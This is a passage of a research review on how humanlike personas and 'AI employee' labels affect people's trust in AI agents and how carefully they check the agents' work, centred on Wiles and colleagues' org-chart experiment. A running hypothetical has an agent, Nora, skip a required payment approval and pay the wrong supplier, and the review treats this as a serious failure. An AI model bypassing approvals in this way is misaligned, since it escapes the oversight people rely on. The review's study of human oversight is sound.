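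*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which participants dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well. Participants attributed less agency to the agents and saw them as less competent and less likeable, but trusted them about as much. The evidence for equal trust was strong in participants' behaviour but ambiguous in what they said about their trust. If seeming human were a major cause of reliance, participants should have relied more on the real humans.

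This evidence is indirect, since the studies compared agents with humans rather than humanlike agents with plain ones. It also fits poorly with the idea that trust depends mainly on apparent competence, because people relied on the agents despite thinking them less competent than humans. Perhaps a small difference in perceived competence doesn't matter when both the agent and the human seem good enough for the task, but the pooled results can't confirm this.

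### Human by design, or human in the eye of the user

Much of the evidence that anthropomorphism increases trust is correlational. People who find an agent more human tend to say they trust it more. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) measured this correlation in an experiment with 1,256 people and also tested whether making an agent more human raises trust.

In one experiment, participants asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot code, and a friendly conversational style or a detached, procedural one. None of these choices, alone or in combination, significantly changed how much participants trusted the chatbot's competence or goodwill. But participants who rated the chatbot as more human trusted it more, with correlations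 of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill.

Reani and colleagues infer that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot feels. Their experiment was too small to rule this out. The most humanlike version scored only 0.57 points higher than the most machinelike one on a seven-point scale of human-likeness. Even if the correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, a difference of that size would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about a tenth of a point, too little to detect reliably with around 157 people per version. But the correlation has simpler explanations. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some may find a chatbot more human because they already trust it.

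The name had especially little effect, with "David" scoring 3.86 for human-likeness and the bot code 3.85. A firm worried about the name "Nora" should probably worry more about how the agent writes, though even the conversational style, which raised human-likeness by 0.29 points, didn't significantly change trust. Participants didn't have to risk any money, so the study can't show whether they would have followed the advice.

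### Intelligence, feelings and advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) went further by measuring both how much people said they trusted ChatGPT and whether they took its advice. It also distinguished between the kinds of mental states people attributed to ChatGPT. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults each answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

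The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions in an earlier study. The advice and the participants' initial answers were each right about 62% of the time. The advice differed from their initial answers on 39% of the questions, and in those cases they switched 58% of the time.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. About half gave these ratings before answering the population questions, and the rest afterwards. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The median rating for consciousness was 6, and 43% of participants chose the lowest possible rating.

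People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported, at the end of the study, more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25) and slightly more trust in its advice about countries (r = 0.11). But they were no more likely to take that advice, and if anything took it slightly less often (r = −0.10). The team's Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation but was inconclusive about whether the true correlation was slightly negative or zero.

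People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it took its advice less often. The evidence for the link with intelligence was stronger (p < 0.001, versus p = 0.042 for experience). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of reliability but suspect that an emotional machine would be volatile or biased. They add that the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem relevant.

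A questionnaire that asked only about general trust would have been misleading here, because people who see consciousness in ChatGPT trust it more in general but did not defer to it too readily. Still, people who said they trusted ChatGPT on the countries task took much more of its advice (r = 0.58), and even general trust predicted advice-taking fairly well (r = 0.41). Perhaps the part of general trust that goes with seeing consciousness is closer to goodwill, which has little bearing on whether to take ChatGPT's advice about countries' populations. When surveying operators, it is safer to ask about a particular task, since "Do you trust Nora to match suppliers?" should reveal more than "Do you trust Nora?"

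The study is correlational. The researchers measured people's beliefs about ChatGPT without changing them, so something else about the participants could explain both their beliefs and their choices. For example, people who used social AI, such as companion apps, more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice. Task order made little difference to ratings of intelligence and experience, which suggests that taking the advice did not itself change those beliefs much. But that doesn't show that making ChatGPT seem more intelligent would lead a given person to follow it more.

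The study also measured reliance, not calibration. The advice was about as accurate as the participants were, so following it barely changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%. People who saw ChatGPT as intelligent relied on it more, but this was not over-reliance in the sense of hurting their accuracy. Participants did not follow the advice more when it was more accurate (r = 0.06) or become more cautious as the task went on, but they had no obvious way to find out which answers were right. The real ChatGPT could probably have answered most such questions correctly, so its reputation was a fair reason to listen.

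### When the advice is bad

Following advice is clearly a mistake when the advice is worse than one's own judgement. This was the case in two experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. Before they made their final decision, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers would be random.

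When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). In the second experiment, their initial judgements were 65% accurate, but accuracy fell to 41% when the robot disagreed.

The robot's human features had very little effect on how often people changed their minds. In the second experiment, some people interacted with an animated humanoid that spoke and gestured, others with a machine that spoke the same lines, and others with a machine that showed its verdicts in a text box and didn't react to their choices. People changed their minds in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid, 69% with the talking machine, and 65% with the text-box machine. Replacing the humanoid with the text box would therefore have prevented few of these changes of mind, though Holbrook and colleagues point out that a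 difference of a few points could matter when lives are at stake.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more in both experiments. But participants rated the humanoid and the text-box machine as almost equally intelligent (4.00 and 3.97 out of 5). This fits with Colombatto and colleagues' results, and with Kadambi and colleagues' finding that competence raises trust far more than warmth does. Again, participants never learned whether their choices were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. An operator who sees complaints from unpaid suppliers has a better chance of noticing that an agent is failing.

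Carter and colleagues measured how well people distinguished good advice from bad. Their participants, 93 students after exclusions, used a simulated periscope to identify 96 ships and the direction each was heading, with advice from an automated system called SAM. SAM was right half the time overall, always in clear weather and never in fog. The researchers warned everyone that SAM struggled in poor visibility, and participants learned the correct answer after each ship.

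SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens, and spoke in one of three voices. The first was a monotone. The second rose and fell like a person's, but at random. The third also rose and fell, but sounded questioning whenever SAM was wrong and certain whenever it was right.

The researchers scored calibration with d′, a statistic that is higher when people accept more of the good advice and less of the bad. The score was 2.06 with the monotone voice and 2.16 with the randomly varying voice, so sounding human made practically no difference. With the voice that signalled doubt, it was 4.54. The humanoid picture didn't affect calibration, but that comparison is weak because people didn't rate it as more human than the lens.

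In the group that heard random inflections, participants' stated trust in SAM did not correlate with their calibration, which is their ability to tell SAM's good advice from its bad advice.

The result for the third voice needs some caution, because the voice expressed doubt about exactly the part of its advice that was wrong, and the researchers had trained people to recognise the tone. No real agent can identify its own errors that reliably, and one that sounded certain while paying the wrong Harlow would probably make matters worse. The human quality of the signal may not have mattered either, since an equally accurate warning light might have worked just as well. Still, the experiment supports the arithmetic about checking 200 payments instead of 1,000. People did better when they learned which advice to doubt, and a more human voice alone didn't give them that information.

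### From advice to action

In all of these experiments except the one with the car, the machine gave advice and a person made the choice. But an agent can act before anyone decides whether to trust it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files and send messages. The students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and they also most wanted it to ask before acting on that task (4.65). Trust didn't show the same drop when the agent checked an assignment for submission, although the stakes were higher.

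The checking rule helps to explain this. Once the agent has sent an email, a check can find a mistake but can't prevent the loss, so d is close to zero. The only useful check comes before the agent acts. The students seem to have understood this and judged the agent task by task instead of giving it one level of trust. But there were only 20 students, each kind of task appeared once, and the agent's persona didn't vary. The ratings also measure how much supervision the students wanted, not how much they would provide after months of using the agent.

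What people say about checking deserves the same caution. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Some of them might check anyway, and some of the others might stop once the work became routine. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking a chatbot may be a habit that has little to do with trust, much as people might reread an email before sending it without doubting their spelling. It also finds that the earlier studies it reviews did not directly test whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. If checking is largely a habit, a charming agent could raise an operator's stated trust a good deal without making them check its work any less.

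### The attribution to worry about

On this evidence, an operator is more likely to check Nora's work too little because Nora seems intelligent than because Nora seems to have feelings. People who think a system is more intelligent follow its advice more, even when the advice is random. Thinking it has feelings doesn't seem to have that effect, and may even lead people to ignore good advice, which is also poor calibration. But believing that Nora is intelligent is dangerous only where the belief is false, as when an operator sees Nora do one task well, or just write fluently, and concludes that Nora is good at every task.

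Few of the experiments vary both a system's persona and its actual reliability. Iris steered as well as the plain car, Holbrook and colleagues' robots were all equally useless, and SAM was right half the time whatever its face or voice. These designs can show whether a persona raises or lowers reliance overall, but not whether it makes people respond less to a system's errors. The choice of measure is often a problem too, since Alipour and colleagues found that most studies of eeriness and trust use subjective measures.

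In an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019), cited by Colombatto and colleagues, human-likeness affected stated trust more than behaviour, and behaviour was more sensitive to the accuracy of the advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied how helpful an assistant was and whether people talked with it or just received a hint. That comparison can separate trust that people build through conversation from learning how often the assistant is right.

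A more direct test for agents like Nora would give operators either a named, chatty agent or a plain one, set each to make errors in either 1% or 5% of its payments, and count how many invoices the operators open over several weeks. Operators should open more invoices when the agent makes more errors. If the persona harms calibration, that difference will be smaller for the named agent.

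## Whether managers check work less carefully when an agent is called an employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran roughly half of that test in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They told managers different things about who had drafted some documents and counted the errors each manager caught, but they did not vary the number of errors in the documents. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her three co-authors are at the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank. The paper is a preliminary draft from March 2026.

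### Agents on the organisation chart

Before the experiment, the team surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Some 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a "work chart", which shows both people and agents. Large firms were more likely to list agents. In addition, 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. The respondents came from a research firm's network of professionals, so these figures may not hold for companies in general.

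Listing an agent on the organizational chart means more at some firms than at others. An executive at a logistics company told the team that an agent called Orion has a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" much as it did human ones, then withdrew some of their planned "rights" after a backlash. But many firms seem undecided about how to present AI. Among surveyed managers whose firms list agents, 76% said that the firm presents AI as a tool and 51% that it presents AI as a teammate.

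Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with "Heath Ledger", an invented agent much like Nora. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes short approval memos and schedules routine invoices for payment, but a human manager has to sign off before any money leaves the firm. The researchers worry that the manager will sign off less carefully if the agent is considered a colleague.

Wiles and colleagues argue that a manager who used a tool to write a budget regards the budget as their own work and checks it as they would a spreadsheet. If an employee wrote it, the manager is supervising someone else's work, and any mistakes seem to belong to that employee. This makes some sense with a human employee, whom the firm can reward, retrain or dismiss. The firm can alter or remove an agent but can't discipline it, so responsibility may seem to move to the agent even though the firm can still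 hold only people to account. The researchers call this gap an "accountability wedge".

Some managers already attribute mistakes to the AI. One told the team that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass quotes another manager, who works with an agent called Kevin and says that after an error people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

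*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) instead recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while people stay responsible for oversight. This is closer to the preceding advice than it looks, because Fuller wants firms to borrow management practices, which they can apply to "Payment Agent 3" without giving it a human name or a colleague's standing.

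### Five documents and three drafters

About a week after the survey, the managers received five documents with deliberate errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) describes two of the errors. One budget listed a contract as a saving although the attached spreadsheet showed expenses rising, and one entry-level job required more than ten years of experience.

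Of the 1,261 managers, 857 came back for this part, and the team analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. The team had randomly assigned these managers to three groups. In the first, 261 managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. In the second, 274 read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The remaining 278 read a similar description of a human employee named Alex. The documents were identical for all three groups.

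The team scored each manager's review on precision and recall. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which really are errors. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 7/10 = 0.70. Recall is the share of errors that the manager caught, here 7/20 = 0.35. The main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 0.47. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a manager can't score well by flagging every line or by flagging only one obvious mistake.

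After the review, the managers could ask for someone else to check the documents too. Nearly everyone did when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers also offered a version in which managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

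### No clear effect on average

Calling the drafter an AI employee had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. The table compares the AI employee group with the AI tool group, first for all managers and then for those whose firms already list agents on an org chart.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Firms that list agents: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
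|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.004 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Asked for a second review, with stakes | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big average effect on checking. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.03 for the change in F1. If calling the agent an employee made the typical manager a worse reviewer, it probably lowered their score by less than a tenth. The increase in accountability assigned to the AI, about 3 points, came closer to statistical significance and may be real.

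When the team later asked who had drafted the documents, about 76% of the tool group and 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly. The rest had forgotten the label or never noticed it, and the team kept them in the analysis, which could have hidden a larger effect. In a real firm, where people hear an agent's name every day, almost nobody would forget it.

The label also made no significant difference, on average, to how confident managers felt about signing off, how worried they were about their jobs, or whether they wanted to adopt AI. It did not change how much decision-making authority they thought the system should have, either. Managers who had read about the human Alex were more willing to delegate decisions, by 23 percentage points, but those who had read about ALEX-3 were not. They seem to have understood that ALEX-3 was still software.

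### Managers whose firms already list agents

The team expected the label to matter mainly where it was believable. Managers who already have agents on the org chart know what "your AI employee" means, but the phrase may seem odd in a survey to those whose firms use AI only as a writing aid.

In firms that list agents, F1 was 0.069 (about 16%) lower when the agent was called an AI employee than when it was called an AI tool. Managers caught about six of every 20 errors instead of seven. In firms that don't list agents, F1 was 0.015 higher with the AI employee label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

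Managers in firms that list agents also asked for a second review more often, 72% against 50%. This is the statistically strongest result. Wiles describes it as passing the job on. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

But asking for a second review may have been sensible, because the typical manager caught well under half of the errors and the rules of the task rewarded asking for help in that case. The team also measured how often managers made the right choice by those rules, which meant asking for a second review when they had done badly and declining one when they had done well. In firms that list agents, managers reviewed less well under the AI employee label, but they made the right choice about a second review more often, by about 17 percentage points. Insights@Questrom, a Boston University publication,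 describes the result as increased "unnecessary escalation", which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

By a rough calculation, more frequent second reviews could make up for the additional errors that first reviewers miss when the AI is called an employee. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer finds 37% of the errors the first reviewer missed. Out of 100 errors in documents from an AI tool, the first reviewer catches 37. The second reviewer would catch about 23 of the other 63 if they saw every document, but they see only half, so they catch about 12, for a total of 49. With an AI employee, the first reviewer catches only 30, but the second sees 72% of the documents and catches about 19 more, which also makes 49.

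So the firm might let through no more errors than before, but it would pay for 72 second reviews instead of 50. The calculation is also optimistic about the AI employee, because a second manager will often miss the same errors as the first. If the label also affects the second reviewer, who then finds only 30% of what remains, the total falls to 45. In firms with no second review, the seven errors that the first reviewer no longer catches all get through.

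### What happened with the human employee

On average, managers scored practically the same on the human Alex's documents as on the AI tool's. If people checked less because the drafter seemed human, managers should have checked Alex's work least of all, but they didn't. The result fits with the pooled studies by Zhou and colleagues, in which people trusted agents and equally capable humans about equally.

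In firms that list agents, managers seem to have had slightly higher F1 scores with Alex than with the tool (by 0.052) and to have asked for a second review less often (by 14 percentage points). These estimates are uncertain and shouldn't be used to support Krass and HCAMag's claim that managers checked most carefully when a person had done the work. Across all managers, there was no such difference.

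The answers about accountability are harder to compare. Managers who read about Alex had no separate option for this employee, so any accountability they assigned to Alex presumably went to "my team", whose share rose by 12 percentage points. Managers who read about ALEX-3 could count it as either the AI system or part of the team. Managers kept a similar share for themselves in both cases, about 59% when the drafter was a tool and 56% when it was a person.

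Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as a hybrid, neither a tool nor a person. They support this with a further test, but it adds no evidence because it is the same statistical model with the human group as the baseline. Its key estimates match the earlier ones to the third decimal place.

### How far to trust the subgroup

Much of the evidence depends on a small number of managers. If 23% of the 813 managers work in firms that list agents, the same share as in the survey, there are about 190 such managers, or a little over 60 for each description of the drafter. Some of them have no F1 score because they submitted no reviewed documents.

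The paper's charts show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and exclude zero more easily. Judging by the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the fall in F1 runs from roughly zero to about 0.14, so the label may have done no harm or about twice as much as the headline estimate. The difference in F1 effects between the two kinds of firm is significant at the 5% level, but the corresponding differences for accountability are significant only at the 10% level.

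The fall of 0.069 also depends on more than a direct comparison of the AI employee and AI tool groups. To make the estimates more precise, the model assumes that calling the drafter human has the same effect in both kinds of firm. But the separate estimates of that effect are +0.052 in firms that list agents and −0.014 elsewhere, so it may differ. Without this assumption, the estimated fall would probably be somewhat smaller and would certainly be less precise.

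A result found only in a subgroup is more convincing if the researchers predicted it. Wiles and colleagues preregistered the experiment and its outcomes, and they give a theoretical reason for the split, but the paper does not say that they preregistered the split itself. They also divided the managers by daily AI use, by firm size and by whether they worked in technology, and found no similar pattern. This makes it less likely that listing agents is just a proxy for enthusiasm about AI. The accountability results fit the split less well. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the label significantly increased the share of accountability assigned to the AI, by 5.5 percentage points, although these firms are less likely to list agents.

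The experiment randomised the label, but not which firms list agents on their organisation charts. The label could therefore have caused a difference within the firms that do, but the experiment can't show why their managers responded to it and others did not. Firms that list agents are larger, their managers in the sample were less senior, and more of these managers had a boss who encouraged AI use. Even when the drafter was labelled a tool, these managers scored lower on the review than other managers and assigned less accountability to themselves.

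The managers may also have followed habits from work. In a firm that lists agents on its org chart, someone else may routinely check what the agents produce. A manager from such a firm who reads that ALEX-3 drafted a budget could reasonably glance through it and send it on. If so, the firm's procedure explains the lighter checking, and adding an agent to the org chart of a firm without that procedure might change nothing.

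The descriptions differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that "you used an AI tool" that they had "recently started using". Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 "has drafted" the budgets and had joined the team six months earlier. New software deserves more suspicion than a colleague of six months, regardless of the label. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart, yet managers did not review Alex's work any worse, which suggests that length of service isn't the whole explanation. But the description also called Alex a "recent hire", and six months without incident may reassure people more about software, which they expect to behave consistently, than about a person.

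### A mind or a job title

The experiment provides limited evidence about anthropomorphism because ALEX-3 had few human features. It had no face, voice or personality, its name looks like a product number, and its description called it "a Generative Artificial Intelligence system". The researchers also did not ask whether managers thought it could plan, understand or feel. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, summarising the experiment for the BCG Henderson Institute, nevertheless describe it as showing what happens when firms "humanize" AI.

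The description did change the manager's own position, from someone who had used a tool to someone whose subordinate had done the work. Wiles gives a similar explanation, saying that managers stop thinking of themselves as working with a tool and start thinking that they are delegating to an employee. People who make an error in a spreadsheet think that they made the mistake, she told HCAMag, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve had made it.

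These managers checked the budgets less well but asked for a second review more often, which supports her explanation over one based on trust. A manager who skimmed ALEX-3's budgets because ALEX-3 seemed clever should have seen less need for anyone else to look at them. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, the label may have reduced the loss managers expected to answer for without changing their estimate of the error rate.

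People can check an agent's work too little even when they aren't confused about what it is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the personal burden of checking against how an institution judges the results. Such a worker can rationally delegate too much and check too little, and a tiny difference in two workers' ability to check may lead them to behave very differently. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) also distinguishes delegating work from checking it, and suggests that people may keep checking a system they trust if they feel personally accountable.

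But delegation can't be the full explanation, because managers delegated to the human Alex too. Perhaps they feel responsible for bringing on a new colleague in a way that they don't for ALEX-3. The data slightly support this. Managers who had read about Alex were about 8 percentage points more willing to give feedback or coaching than those who had read about a tool, while the AI employee label made no significant difference. Or perhaps, as Wiles suggests, managers assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

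A follow-up could separate the persona from the role. Some managers would read that they had used a tool, and others that an agent reporting to them had done the work. Half of each group would deal with a friendly agent called Nora, and the other half with one called Payment Agent 3. If the role, rather than the persona, makes managers check less carefully, removing the name and friendly manner from an agent on the organisation chart would not reduce the risk.

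### How 16% became 18%

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team. It reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who thought an AI employee had done the work identified 18% fewer errors. It doesn't mention that this result comes from the managers whose firms list agents, or that the average effect was close to zero. The survey included more than 1,200 managers, but the 18% figure comes from a comparison within a group of perhaps 190.

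The gap between 16% and 18% is less important than it looks. The March paper's 16% is the fall in F1, which dropped by 0.069 from 0.44, although its abstract calls this a fall in "error catching". Recall, the share of errors caught, dropped by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. BCG's 18% is probably this fall in recall, calculated from slightly different data or rounded differently.

Some press accounts went further than the March paper. Rogelberg, writing in *Fortune*, reports that participants given an AI employee were 7% more concerned about losing their roles and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use AI. In the March paper, such worries appear only as correlations in the survey. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried about their jobs, but also more optimistic about AI and more eager to adopt it. In the experiment, where the label was randomly assigned,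 it had no significant effect on concern about jobs. Confluence (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, presents the subgroup's results as if they applied to managers generally, but Krass and HCAMag say that the label made little difference to most managers.

BCG sells advice on introducing AI, and its summary of the study recommends that firms redesign their workflows, which consultants help with. That is a reason to prefer the paper to the summaries. The paper is fairly candid, since it reports the null average before the subgroup results. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG authors, told Rogelberg that the team isn't telling firms to keep AI off the org chart or to stop naming it, only to expect a change in behaviour and manage it.

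According to HCAMag, a July 2026 revision of the paper is subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight" instead of the March version's "Evidence on Oversight and Accountability". The 16% figure is unchanged. Judging by the new subtitle, the team seems to put more weight on delegation now, which fits the results better than the idea that managers see a mind in the agent.

### Missing errors without a persona

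People also miss many errors when nobody has given the agent a name or a job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" fault that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

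Participants handed in faulty code 43 times across 71 tasks with a silent fault. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nora's payment to Harlow Print was also a silent fault.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, these people made some effort to check the work beyond running the automatic checks, but often they did the wrong thing. In 23 tasks they only reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example could not reveal this error, and neither could a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

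In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. In five of these they looked at the evidence but didn't understand what it meant, and in another four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

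An obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent fault came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 such faults. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, people overseeing an agent that is usually right may miss many of its errors, because nearly every error will come after a run of successes.

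The setting was artificial, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did no better with an unnamed AI tool, and caught only about 41% of the errors in 20 minutes.

A humanlike design might still make matters worse by distracting people from the work, as with the industrial robot whose face people found distracting. This can't explain the results for ALEX-3, which had no face. Eye movements also don't reliably show whether people are checking properly. Dissanayake and colleagues used smart glasses to record where participants looked, and found that overall, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in the tasks where they fixed the silent fault. But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed another. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average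 of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

In firms that list agents, managers missed about 63% of the errors when a tool had drafted the documents and about 70% when ALEX-3 had. Even if the label caused the whole difference, managers would still miss about nine tenths as many errors with ALEX-3 off the chart.

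## Whether people forgive human-like agents and hesitate to stop them

The people in those experiments missed most of the errors, but someone who notices one still has to decide what to do about the agent. When Harlow Paints complains that it hasn't received its £14,200, Nora's supervisor might keep trusting the agent to match suppliers, or decide that skipping the approval wasn't serious. The supervisor might also condemn what the agent did but leave it running because switching it off feels harsh.

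A supervisor can do any one of these without the others, and they aren't always mistakes. Suppose an agent has made 10 errors in its last 1,000 payments and then pays the wrong supplier. Its error rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which is little reason to trust it less, so a supervisor who treats the error as a slip is roughly right. Treating the skipped approval as a slip would be a serious mistake, because skipping it puts every large payment in doubt.

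### Why a mind might earn sympathy or anger

If the pattern Gray and colleagues found also holds for failures, an agent that seems to have feelings might attract sympathy, while one that seems to have intentions might attract anger. A single sentence can suggest both feelings and intentions. If Nora writes "I'm so sorry, I should have asked you first", the apology implies that Nora can feel regret, and also that it knew the rule and could have followed it.

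Anger could also have a simpler cause. A name and a friendly manner may lead people to expect more of a system, so an ordinary failure disappoints them more, even if they make no moral judgement about the agent.

### Trust that falls more slowly

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence for leniency. In three experiments, a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain.

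Since the advice was getting worse, people who kept trusting the adviser risked relying on it too much. But people may also abandon a plain computer too quickly after a few errors, in which case the slower loss of trust in the human-like adviser would be closer to the right response. Which happened depends on how far trust fell compared with accuracy, not just on which adviser people still trusted more.

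The effect may not be robust. In a later replication, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley likewise report in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* that simple human-like cues neither made an automated agent seem more human nor improved trust in it. If a name doesn't make an agent seem human, it can't make people much more patient with the agent.

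*Robots at work* (Yam, Bigman and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence that people forgive machines they think can feel. It reports a field study in the world's first robot-staffed hotel, followed by a laboratory experiment with a service robot. Customers were generally more satisfied when they anthropomorphized the robots, and service failures reduced satisfaction less among people who thought the robots could feel. Perceived agency made no such difference, as one would expect if people sympathize with robots they think can feel.

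It is less clear that guests forgave the robots because they saw them as having feelings. Guests who enjoyed the hotel's novelty may have been more willing both to attribute feelings to the robots and to forgive their mistakes. Forgiving a mistake is also easier for guests because someone else has to fix it.

### Angry customers and an algorithm called Charles

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that human-like design made matters worse when customers were already angry. One of its five studies used 461,689 chats between customers and a telecommunications company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers rated about 7.5% of the chats. Those who used angry words gave lower ratings when they addressed the chatbot by name more often, but using the name made no significant difference among those who showed no anger.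 This result alone is weak evidence, because exasperated people sometimes use a name to scold.

The experiments are more informative. In one, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half also read about delays and unhelpful phone calls, meant to make them angry. Everyone then dealt with a chatbot, either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote "I". Neither version clearly solved the problem. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5, against 2.58 for the plain version. Among those who read the neutral story, Jamie scored slightly higher (3.44 against 3.16), though that difference could be due to chance.

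When the team ran the same study with a sad story in place of the angry one, Jamie scored clearly higher than the plain version, 2.53 against 1.90. So customers treated much the same chatbot, giving the same unhelpful answers, more harshly or more kindly for being human-like, depending on their mood. A supervisor who has to explain a lost £14,200 to the finance director might be angry or sad, so it is hard to predict what effect Nora's persona would have.

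Giving an algorithm a human name can make people harsher toward the firm that uses it when it makes an error. In *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), 372 people read that an investment firm had lost its customers' money. Each was told that the error was made by a financial manager, a "financial algorithm program", or "financial algorithm program Charles". They rated the firm 4.25 on average when the program had no name, 3.74 when it was called Charles, and 3.63 when the human manager was responsible. The difference between the two programs was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants could also promise part of a $5 bonus, which they had a chance of winning, to a charity through the firm. They offered an average of $2.05 after the nameless program's error and $1.60 after Charles's.

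Describing algorithms as able to learn had a similar effect. In another of the pair's experiments, 310 people read that Twitter had shown some users offensive posts. They rated Twitter 4.76 when "algorithms" had chosen the posts, 4.21 when "machine learning algorithms" that learn from past data had chosen them, and 4.20 when employees had. If people judge learning systems more as they judge employees, AI agents, with or without a persona, may get little of the leniency that people show towards simpler software.

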